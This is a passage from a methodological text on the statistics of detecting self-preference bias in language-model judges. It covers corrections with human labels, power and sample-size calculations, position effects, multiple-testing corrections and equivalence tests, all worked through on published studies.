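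Newer versions of the method avoid this loss by giving the model labels less weight when they are inaccurate. The gain then depends on the squared correlation $r^2$ between the two kinds of label. With $m$ human labels among $N$ examples, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human labels as

$$\frac{m}{1 - r^2(1 - m/N)}.$$

The win rates and disagreements that Chen and colleagues report imply an $r^2$ of about 0.19. In a set of 500 examples, 100 of them labeled by humans, adding the model labels would make the estimate about as precise as 118 human labels alone would. Arawjo suggests aiming for an $r^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a model below 0.2 not worth using.

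The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that did not differ and ran standard tests on uncorrected scores from biased judges. For yes-or-no labels, one setting with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually called almost perfect agreement, produced false positives about 37% of the time. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because low random noise increases a judge's agreement with people but also makes its small systematic errors statistically significant. With the correction, false-positive rates stayed close to 5% in about 3.7 million simulated tests.

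Arawjo also tested the method on 860 real student essays about four topics. Average scores from six language models differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time.

These results hold only if the analyst chose the examples for human labelling at random and did not also use them to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. When several comparisons share a prompt, the analyst should sample whole prompts at random and cluster both parts of the standard error by prompt.

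Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate the judge's error rates instead of its average error. Their aim is to certify that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance $\tau$. They use a small human-labelled set to estimate $h$, the rate at which the judge flags real failures, and $f$, the rate at which it flags good responses by mistake. If the true failure rate were exactly $\tau$, the judge would flag a share of

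$$\tau' = f + (h - f)\tau.$$

To certify the model, the judge must flag clearly less than this. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is

$$\tau' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\tau'(1 - \tau')}{n_J} + \frac{\tau^2 h(1 - h)}{n_1} + \frac{(1 - \tau)^2 f(1 - f)}{n_0}},$$

where $n_J$ is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and good responses in the human-labelled set.

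Suppose the tolerance is 25%, $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.2, and there are 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of which are failures. Then $\tau'$ is 37.5%. Treating the judge's error rates as known gives a threshold of 36.7%. Allowing for their uncertainty lowers it to 31.2%, because the 100 human labels account for 98% of the variance. If the model's true failure rate were 15%, a test on the human labels alone would have more power than one that used this judge. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, using the judge would increase the power.

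In most of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference had more power than their own method. They accept this because their method shows how a judge errs, which helps an analyst choose a better judge.

The same algebra can correct a win rate. If a gold judge records a win for the tested judge in a share $w$ of comparisons, the corrected rate is $(w - f)/(h - f)$, where $h$ is now the share of real wins that the gold judge records as wins, and $f$ is the share of real losses that it records as wins. Both $h$ and $f$ may change with the models being compared, so the analyst needs human labels for each pair of models.

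## How noise limits the bias a test can detect

The standard error also determines how small a bias an experiment can find. If a judge favours its own answers by 3 points and the estimate is typically off by 5 points, the test will usually fail to detect the bias. An analyst with a rough idea of how much the paired differences will vary can work this out before paying for any judgments.

### Splitting the variance

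Suppose a judge votes for its own answer with probability 0.7 on one question and for the proxy's answer with probability 0.5, a difference of 0.2. On the next question both probabilities are 0.9, so the difference is zero. The difference would vary between questions even if the analyst knew every probability exactly. Recording a single verdict per comparison adds more variation, because each verdict is a 1 or a 0 and could change on another run.

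Miller separates the two parts. Let $x_{A,i}$ and $x_{B,i}$ be the averages that the two measurements on example $i$ would reach over endless repeated calls, and let $\epsilon_{A,i}$ and $\epsilon_{B,i}$ be the random departures from those averages on one call. Then

$$A_i - B_i = (x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}) + (\epsilon_{A,i} - \epsilon_{B,i}).$$

The variance of the first bracket across examples is $\omega^2$. The average variance of a single call around its own mean is $\sigma_A^2$ for one measurement and $\sigma_B^2$ for the other. A verdict with vote probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 when $p$ is 0.7. Averaging $K_A$ calls for the first measurement and $K_B$ for the second divides these variances by the number of calls, so

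$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}.$$

There is no covariance between the two $\epsilon$ terms because they come from separate calls.

### From the standard error to a sample size

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true bias is $\delta$, the estimates from repeated experiments form a bell curve centred on $\delta$, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For a power of 80%, that point must coincide with the rejection threshold:

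$$\delta - 0.84\,\text{SE} = 1.96\,\text{SE}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = 2.80\,\text{SE}.$$

This $\delta$ is the minimum detectable effect. For other choices of significance level and power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ replaces 1.96 and $z_\beta$ replaces 0.84. Substituting the formula for the standard error gives

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}},$$

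and solving for $n$ gives the number of independent examples needed:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right).$$

Halving the bias to be detected quadruples the number of examples needed. A one-sided test uses a critical value of 1.645 instead of 1.96 and needs 21% fewer examples. If several examples share a prompt, the three variances must account for clustering by prompt.

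In Miller's example, the scores are probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the aim is to detect a difference of 3 points. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, but uses the mistaken variance of 1/9 mentioned earlier. With the correct variance of 1/12, it requires 727.

Some studies report 1.96 standard errors as the minimum detectable difference, leaving out the further 0.84 needed for 80% power. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used this calculation in an analysis of 350,000 judgments of benchmark answers and reported minimum detectable differences of 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, for thirty questions and one judge. For 80% power, the range is 0.83 to 1.77 points. The median improvement Anand found in published papers was 0.28 points.

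### What repeated judging can and cannot reduce

Repeated calls reduce only the judge's randomness. If the vote probabilities are spread evenly as before but the verdicts are sampled, $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 1/6. With 198 questions and one call per comparison, the minimum detectable effect is 12.9 points. Ten calls per comparison lower it to 6.8 points, and more calls cannot lower it below 5.7. Judging 1,980 questions once takes as many calls as judging 198 questions ten times, but lowers the minimum detectable effect to 4.1 points.

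New questions are therefore always the better use of a fixed number of calls. Repeats make sense when examples are scarce or expensive, for instance because people have to label them. If preparing one example costs as much as $c$ rounds of judging, the cheapest design uses about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\omega^2}}$$

rounds per example. With the variances above and $c = 25$, that is ten.

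When a judge votes without writing an explanation first, the analyst can remove the judge's randomness by reading the vote probabilities directly. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always produces its most likely token, also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it. It rounds every vote probability to 0 or 1. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rounding triples their variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated calls can't reduce that variance. Rounding can also change the average. A judge whose probabilities of voting for itself are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 has a self-vote rate of 67%, but at temperature zero it votes for itself 75% of the time.

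Repeated judging doesn't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right in 46.3% of cases on LLMBar, a test of judges, with a single vote and in 48.2% with a majority of five. Repeated judging also doesn't average out variation in the responses, because a model may write a better or worse answer each time it answers a question. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers from each model to every question and had each answer judged three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answers as between judgings of the same answer. In a study of self-preference with one answer per question, the variation between answers is part of $\omega^2$, and only generating more answers or using more questions can average it out.

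When the goal is to compare models, adding questions also helps only up to a point. Some judges consistently score a particular model higher than other judges do, and Anand found that this alone keeps the smallest detectable difference under a single judge at 0.40 to 1.09 points, however many questions the benchmark has. One example is self-preference, which is noise when ranking models but is what researchers studying the judge want to measure.

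### How large the two parts are

To estimate $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the analyst needs repeated calls on at least a sample of examples, and each call has to generate a new reply. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, and 99.8% of the repeats returned an identical copy, so the judges appeared to have no randomness.

Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models on tests of correctness. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the randomness of the answers. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it was only about a sixth, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. In one such comparison,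 averaging over five successive stages of training raised $z$ from 1.7 to 3.5.

The split depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do, randomness contributed more of the variance at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the total variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$ when each model answers each question once, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points.

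The rule also fits the judge's votes in the earlier 200-question example quite well. It predicts a variance of about 0.24 from the vote rates of 46% and 37%, and the actual variance was 0.26. The minimum detectable effect in that experiment was 10.1 points, so if the true bias were the 9 points observed, the test would have reached significance only about 70% of the time.

Judges are much more random on some questions than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked two OpenAI models to compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few close questions produced most of the disagreement. Ignoring ties, an average of 13.6% implies a variance of at most 0.12 per verdict, about half that of a coin flip. Some of that variance comes from the order of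 the responses, which the study shuffled between trials.

A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. Repeating trials this way is useful for settling individual comparisons. But a bias estimate averages over many questions, so the analyst can leave individual verdicts uncertain and use the calls on new questions.

### What this means for self-preference

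A standard deviation of 30 points is a reasonable starting assumption for differences in vote probability. At that level of noise, a test needs 785 examples to detect a 3-point self-preference with 80% power. With 99 examples, the minimum detectable effect is 8.4 points, and with 29, it is 15.6 points.

| Standard deviation | Examples needed to detect 3 points | Detectable with 100 examples | Detectable with 20 examples |
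|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 23 | 462 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| 30 | 785 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 2,181 | 14.0 | 31.3 |

*Two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, in percentage points. With 20 examples, the t distribution makes the detectable effect slightly larger.*

The second row matches the overall standard deviation of 23 points that Roytburg and colleagues report for their matched differences. They do not report one for each judge, but their results are enough to calculate it. The p-value determines the $t$ statistic, dividing the mean difference by $t$ gives the standard error, and multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the standard deviation.

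For Gemma-2-27B on MATH500, the mean difference was 1.4 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.320 and 99 losses. That p-value corresponds to a $t$ of 0.47, so the standard error is about 3.0 points and the standard deviation about 30. For Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP+, the mean difference was 1.0 point, with a p-value of 0.014 and 107 losses. That gives a $t$ of 2.23, a standard error of 0.45 points and a standard deviation of only about 5.

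| Judge and dataset | Losses | Difference | Standard error | Standard deviation | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, MATH500 | 99 | +1.4 | 3.0 | 30 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 123 | +0.9 | 2.9 | 33 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MBPP+ | 65 | +8.4 | 3.6 | 29 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP+ | 107 | +1.0 | 0.4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 29 | +9.4 | 5.6 | 30 | 15.6 |
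| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | +20.0 | 5.0 | 22 | 14.0 |

*Back-calculated from the results of Roytburg and colleagues, in percentage points, for a two-sided test with 80% power. Rounding in the published figures makes the small differences less certain.*

With similar numbers of losses, the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B could detect a bias about a seventh as large as the experiment on Gemma-2-27B could. Llama's 1.0-point difference was therefore significant, while Gemma's 1.4-point difference was not. A judge will have a small standard deviation if its votes hardly depend on which of two wrong answers it sees, whether or not it can tell good code from bad. The precision of the Llama experiment is therefore not necessarily a sign of a good judge.

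These standard deviations depend on the printed $N$ being the number of losses that entered the test. Roytburg and colleagues describe it only as the number of incorrect examples, and the test leaves out losses without a matching proxy. If only half of Gemma's 99 losses had a proxy, its standard deviation would be about 21 points instead of 30. The standard errors and minimum detectable effects would hardly change, because they are calculated from the mean difference and the p-value. They still depend on the paper's assumption that losses on the same prompt are independent.

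Gemma's standard deviation is close to 30 on all three tasks, which suggests that an analyst can sometimes use the standard deviation from an old study to plan a new one. A small pilot is less reliable. With 20 examples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%, so the required sample size is off by about a third.

### Stronger judges leave less to test

A matched-proxy test uses only questions that the judge got wrong, so the sample shrinks as the judge improves. On the same MATH500 problems and against the same seven opponents, Llama-3.2-3B had 144 losses, Qwen2.5-3B had 71 and Qwen2.5-72B had 20. If the standard deviation is 30 points, 144 losses are enough to detect a bias of 7 points, but with 20 losses the bias must be about 19 points to be detected. Detecting a bias of 3 points takes about 785 losses, and at the same loss rate Qwen2.5-72B would have to attempt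 nearly 20,000 problems to produce that many.

This limit is awkward because developers mostly want strong models as judges. Repeated judging would not have helped, since Roytburg and colleagues already read the vote probabilities. Adding reference models produces more losses, but on the same few problems. The most direct solution is to use harder questions, though the result then applies only to hard questions. Another option is a design that doesn't depend on losses, such as comparing several judges' ratings of the same answers.

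### A study with power to spare

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* took that approach and planned its sample size. For scores, it aimed to detect a bias of 0.30 standard deviations of the paired differences ($d = 0.30$). For 90% power, the formula gives $(1.96 + 1.28)^2/0.30^2 \approx 117$ pairs, and allowing for the t distribution raises this to the study's figure of 119. For 80% power, 90 pairs would have been enough. The study used 620 questions, enough to detect an effect of 0.11 standard deviations with 80% power, and 200 simulated consultations, enough to detect 0.20.

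Researchers can use a standardised effect to plan a test without knowing the standard deviation, but they can't tell from it alone whether the bias is large enough to matter. In the matched-proxy tests, $d = 0.30$ would be 9 points for Gemma-2-27B on MATH500 and 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP+.

The minimum detectable effect can be calculated from the published confidence intervals. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, and an effect must be 2.80 standard errors to be detected with 80% power, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.71 times the interval's width. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interval runs from 2.84 to 3.04 positions, this is 0.14 positions. Across the eight judges, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.17 positions for ranks and from 0.02 to 0.07 points for scores on the five-point scale. The smallest rank bias in the study, 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model, was almost twice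 the largest minimum detectable effect for ranks, and all eight results remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The effects measured in the follow-up experiments were closer to, or below, the smallest that the experiments could detect. With only 100 questions and no list of criteria, the smaller Qwen model's rank bias was 0.16 positions, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.35, and the smallest bias that design could detect was 0.28. When 200 questions were judged with the models' names visible, the average bias across all eight judges fell by 0.09 positions, slightly more than the smallest detectable change of 0.08. For each Qwen judge alone, the smallest detectable change was 0.19, so the experiment could not reliably show whether either had changed by the average amount.

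Each model answered every question once, and each judge ranked the answers once. The confidence intervals still include the randomness in answering and judging, because it adds to the variation between questions. But the data cannot show how much of that variation is random, or how much repeated judging would have reduced it.

High power also makes flaws in a study more likely to produce a false finding of bias. As explained earlier, judges that rank their own answers too high can make a fair judge on the same panel appear biased by about 0.17 positions. An experiment able to detect a bias of that size would usually declare the fair judge biased.

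### Order reversals

When swapping the two responses reverses a verdict, the cause may be randomness or a preference for a position. Awuni and colleagues show how the rate of reversals can sometimes tell them apart. Suppose a judge prefers one of the responses and picks it with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. It reverses if it picks the preferred response only the first time or only the second, so the reversal rate is

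$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This peaks at 50%, when $p$ is 0.5. Mixing easy and hard pairs cannot raise it above 50%, because the limit applies to each pair separately.

In their experiment, 55.4% of pairs reversed, so randomness of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. The rates were 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability $q$ reverses a pair whenever it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma's rate corresponds to a $q$ of 0.88 and Yi's to 0.63. The evidence for Yi is weaker, since its rate is only 2.3 standard errors above 50% even if all 1,164 of its pairs count as independent. The rates for Llama and Qwen are compatible with randomness, a mild preference for a position, or both.

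Reversals are less common with stronger judges. On LLMBar, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a reversal rate of 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for several versions of MiniMax, a much more capable model. On JudgeBench, another test of judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that verdicts stayed the same after the swap in 85% of cases for OpenAI's o1-preview but only 40% for JudgeLM-7B. Even a modest position effect can exceed the differences researchers want to measure. In Anand's pairwise experiment, a model's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its response came first.

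Averaging the two orders cancels the position effect, but it also shrinks the measured size of any real preference. Suppose a judge follows position on 55.4% of pairs and content on the rest, where it picks its own family's response 60% of the time. When it follows position, each response wins in one of the two orders, so its own family's win rate on those pairs is 0.5. The overall win rate is $0.554 \times 0.5 + 0.446 \times 0.6 = 0.545$, so a preference 10 points above 50% is measured as 4.5 points.

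Showing each pair in a single random order would shrink the preference by the same amount and also add noise. With both orders, pairs whose verdict changes with the order add neither noise nor information. If a share $c$ of pairs keeps the same verdict in both orders, detecting the same underlying preference takes about $1/c$ times as many pairs. That is 2.2 times as many at the panel's average rate and 4.7 times as many for Gemma.

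Vote probabilities lose less information than verdicts. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45, the two verdicts reverse and count as a tie, but the average probability of 0.60 still shows a preference 10 points above 0.50.

### Why keeping only the consistent pairs is no correction

When Awuni and colleagues dropped the reversed pairs and measured the preference on the rest, the average extra support that judges gave their own family rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They rightly present this as a sensitivity check rather than a better estimate.

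A judge with no position effect at all shows what goes wrong. Suppose it picks its own family's response with probability 0.55 every time. Averaging both orders gives 0.55, which is correct. Among pairs with the same winner twice, however, the share won by its own family is

$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2 + 0.45^2} = \frac{0.3025}{0.5050} = 0.60.$$

Dropping the reversals doubles the preference from 5 points to 10, because the judge is more likely to vote twice for the side it favours than twice for the other.

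The selection also changes the mix of judges and comparisons. At the reported rates, Qwen supplies about 32% of the consistent pairs and Gemma about 12%, instead of 25% each. The families no longer appear equally often, so differences in their strength may not cancel. If the reversed pairs had only diluted the preference evenly, removing them would have raised it to $6.7/0.446 = 15$ points. The changed mix must therefore account for part of the rise to 21.1 points.

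### Why weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power often misses real biases, and when it does find one, the estimate is usually too large. Suppose a judge's true self-preference is 3 points, the standard deviation is 30, and the study has 99 examples. The standard error is 3.0, so an estimate must be at least 5.9 points from zero to be significant, which is about twice the true value.

The bell curve gives the rest. The true bias lies 0.995 standard errors above zero, and the threshold is 0.965 standard errors above that. About 16.7% of estimates exceed it, and another 0.2% are significant in the wrong direction, so the power is 17%. For the positive results, the average is

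$$0.995 + \frac{\varphi(0.965)}{0.167} = 0.995 + \frac{0.250}{0.167} = 2.49$$

standard errors, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. That is 7.5 points, two and a half times the true bias.

| Examples | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10.9 | 8% | 13.4 | 7% |
| 99 | 5.9 | 17% | 7.5 | 1% |
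| 200 | 4.2 | 29% | 5.5 | 0.1% |
| 785 | 2.1 | 80% | 3.4 | almost none |

*Two-sided tests of a true 3-point bias with a standard deviation of 30, in percentage points unless marked, using the bell-curve approximation.*

Averaged over all repetitions of the experiment, the estimates come to 3 points at every sample size, so they are not biased. The exaggeration appears when researchers report, or readers remember, only the significant ones.

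On MATH500, Roytburg and colleagues found significant self-preference only in the two judges with the fewest losses. The difference was 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B, which had 20 losses, and 12.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B, which had 24. Larger models may really favour themselves more, and the 72-billion-parameter model's p-value of 0.0004 is too small to dismiss as luck. But with 20 losses, an estimate had to be at least about 8.6 points to reach significance even in their one-sided test, so any significant result from this sample would be large. Averages over significant results, such as the 10.1 points for the study's 28 significant differences, also leave out estimates too small to reach significance.

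*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It searched for biases that models do not mention when explaining their decisions. It tested each candidate bias on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and detected 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. The smallest were detected with the larger samples or the less strict significance thresholds. It also lists minimum detectable effects for different sample sizes, so readers can see which biases it would probably have missed.

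The minimum detectable effect is most useful when compared with a bias that would matter in practice, such as the gap between two neighbouring models on a leaderboard. *JudgeSense* instead compares it with the effect observed in each experiment, and calls 36 of its 87 combinations of judge and task underpowered because the observed effect was smaller. If both figures use the same standard error, that comparison adds nothing to the p-value. With 80% power and a 5% test, an estimate is smaller than the minimum detectable effect when $z$ is below 2.80, or the two-sided p-value is above 0.005, so a statistically significant result with a p-value of 0.02 would count as underpowered.

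## Testing many judges and reading a non-significant result

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive for one unbiased judge in twenty. Studies of judge bias seldom run only one test, because they usually cover several judges, several datasets or both. Roytburg and colleagues report results for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. If every true difference were exactly zero, 54 tests would still produce 2.7 significant results on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

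$$1 - 0.95^{54} = 0.94.$$

If no judge is biased and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 40% with ten judges and 64% with 20. A reader who is told only about the judge that appears most biased in a study of many judges therefore cannot tell from its p-value whether the bias is real.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose an analyst runs $m$ tests and sorts the p-values from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}$.

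The Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ is usually 0.05. With 54 tests, the threshold is 0.00093. The correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of one or more false positives among all the tests. Each test of a true null hypothesis has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false positive. The family-wise error rate is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most $\alpha$, even if the tests are related.

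Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can reject more hypotheses. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and rejects hypotheses in that order until the $k$-th p-value exceeds $\alpha/(m-k+1)$. The threshold can rise with $k$ because each correct rejection leaves one fewer hypothesis that could produce a false positive.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among all rejections. It finds the largest $k$ for which

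$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. In the results of Roytburg and colleagues, 28 p-values are 0.022 or less. If all 54 null hypotheses were true, about 54 × 0.022 = 1.2 p-values would be that small by chance. That is 4% of 28, which is below the 5% limit. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

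An analyst who will publicly call a particular judge biased may not want to risk even one false positive, and should use Holm. Someone screening 50 judges for closer study can accept a few false positives, and will miss fewer biased judges with Benjamini-Hochberg.

### The 54 results after correction

| Dataset | Rows | p < 0.05 | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
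| QuALITY | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Translation and TruthfulQA | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| MATH500 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MMLU | 11 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| MBPP+ | 11 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 28 |

*Results in favour of the judge that pass each correction, recounted from the one-sided p-values of* Roytburg and colleagues*.*

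Sixteen rows have p-values below 0.0001 and pass every correction. Three more, with p-values between 0.00029 and 0.00053, also pass Bonferroni. Qwen2.5-72B on MBPP+, at 0.00098, narrowly fails Bonferroni but passes Holm, because it has the 20th smallest p-value and Holm's threshold at that rank is 0.05/35 = 0.0014. Qwen2.5-14B on the same dataset, at 0.001, also passes Holm. The next p-value is 0.007, well above its threshold of 0.0015, so Holm's procedure stops after 21 rows. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all 28.

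The general finding that some judges favour their own losing answers therefore still holds, but the evidence about particular judges is weaker. On MATH500, only the result for Qwen2.5-72B remains significant after the Holm correction. Qwen2.5-32B's difference of 12.4 points, based on 24 losses, is no longer significant, while Llama-3.1-8B's difference of 3.1 points on translation, based on 690 losses, still is.

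The outcome can also depend on which tests the analyst corrects together. If the eleven MATH500 tests form their own family, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/11 = 0.009, and Qwen2.5-32B's p-value of 0.019 is above it. In the family of 54 tests, the same p-value is below its threshold, because the small p-values on other datasets raise that threshold. The analyst should therefore define the family before seeing the results, and a sensible family contains every test that could support the same claim.

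A two-sided analysis would double the p-values of the 28 results and include the 13 rows in which judges favoured the proxies. Benjamini-Hochberg would then keep 37 of the 41 results as significant, 25 in the judges' favour and 12 in the proxies' favour.

These corrections assume that each p-value is correct. Roytburg and colleagues treat losses on the same prompt as independent, and if the correct standard errors were 40% larger than theirs, five of the 28 p-values would rise above 0.05 before any correction for the number of tests. Poorly matched proxies would be a problem even with correct standard errors, because a real difference in quality can produce very small p-values even without bias.

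### How other studies handled many tests

Chae and colleagues applied Holm's procedure to their ten comparisons of judges' scores for their own and other models' selections. They report adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. The procedure multiplies the $k$-th smallest p-value by $m-k+1$ and raises any result that is lower than the previous one to match it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the sixth-smallest p-value, so its adjusted value of 0.35 corresponds to an original value of 0.07. After adjustment, five judges still showed a significant difference, three in their own favour and two against themselves. In the label experiment, the team tested whether each judge's scores under each of the two labels differed from its unlabelled scores. They marked 17 of the 20 results as significant, without stating a correction for multiple tests.

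Awuni and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their four model families. The choice made no difference, since their largest p-value was 0.012 and even Bonferroni's threshold would have been 0.0125.

The two-out-of-three rule in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* does not correct for testing 20 judges. If no judge were biased and the three tests nearly always agreed, about one judge in 20 would come out significant. The study found 17 significant results. Based on the published rates, 16 of them are more than four standard errors from zero if the pairs are independent. The other, Kimi-Linear-48B, has a bias of −4.3 points and a p-value of about 0.04. It would not be significant after a Holm correction but would narrowly remain so under Benjamini-Hochberg.

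### Why "not significant" does not mean "unbiased"

A test on a small sample can miss a real bias, and correcting for many tests makes a miss more likely. With 54 one-sided tests, Bonferroni raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.11 standard errors. At 80% power, this increases the minimum detectable effect by 59%, so detecting the same bias takes 2.5 times as many examples.

When one judge's result is significant and another's is not, the two judges may still be equally biased. Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself by 1.0 point on MBPP+ (p = 0.014), and Qwen2.5-7B favoured itself by 9.4 points on MATH500 (p = 0.051). A list of significant results would include Llama and leave out Qwen, although Qwen's estimated bias is nine times as large. To find out whether they differ, the analyst has to test the difference itself. It is 8.4 points, with a standard error of

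$$\sqrt{5.6^2 + 0.45^2} = 5.6,$$

so $z$ is 1.5 and the two-sided p-value is 0.13. The data do not establish that either judge is more biased than the other. If both judges had answered the same questions, the analyst could subtract one judge's difference from the other's on each question and run a paired test.

Chae and colleagues sorted judges into types by which label effects were significant. They classed Mistral Large 3 as responding to both labels and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as responding only to the "own" label. Yet DeepSeek's non-significant shift under the "other" label was 0.10 points, slightly larger than Mistral's significant shift of 0.08 points under the "own" label. The types therefore partly reflect how precisely the study measured each judge's shifts.

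### Equivalence tests

To show that a bias is negligible, the analyst swaps the roles of the hypotheses. With a margin $\Delta$ for the largest bias that would not matter, the null hypothesis is that the true bias is at least that large in one direction or the other:

$$H_0: |\text{bias}| \ge \Delta.$$

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. With an estimate $\hat{b}$, the analyst calculates

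$$z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\Delta - \hat{b}}{\text{SE}}, \qquad z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\hat{b} + \Delta}{\text{SE}},$$

and concludes that the bias is within the margin if both exceed 1.645. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to compressed models, explains why an ordinary test cannot do this job: in a small enough evaluation, no difference is detectable. In an equivalence test, a small study fails to show equivalence instead of appearing to show it.

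The blind ratings of Chae and colleagues do rule out a meaningful bias. For the eight judges that remained after the exclusions, average self-preference was +0.003 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06, which implies a standard error of about 0.028. With a margin of 0.1 points, the two test statistics are 3.5 and 3.7, so the data contradict a bias of 0.1 points or more in either direction.

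The conclusion applies only to the average over these eight judges and four criteria. On originality alone, the same judges scored their own selections 0.13 points lower, with an interval from −0.21 to −0.05, which extends well beyond the margin. When the analysis included all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the 90% interval was about −0.04 to 0.40, so it does not rule out a bias of 0.3 points.

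Gemma-2-27B's result on MATH500 is also non-significant but rules out far less. Its matched difference was +1.4 points, with a standard error of 3.0 and a 95% interval from about −4.5 to 7.3 points. With a margin of 3 points, $z_{\text{upper}}$ is only 0.53. The result is compatible with no bias and with a self-preference of 6 points.

An analyst can also report the smallest margin that the data support, $|\hat{b}| + 1.645\,\text{SE}$, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation. This margin is 0.05 scale points for the eight judges and about 6.4 percentage points for Gemma. Readers can then compare it with the margin that suits their purpose.

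A bias can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, because a significant result is evidence that the bias is not zero, not that it is large. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all lay within its margin of 10 points.

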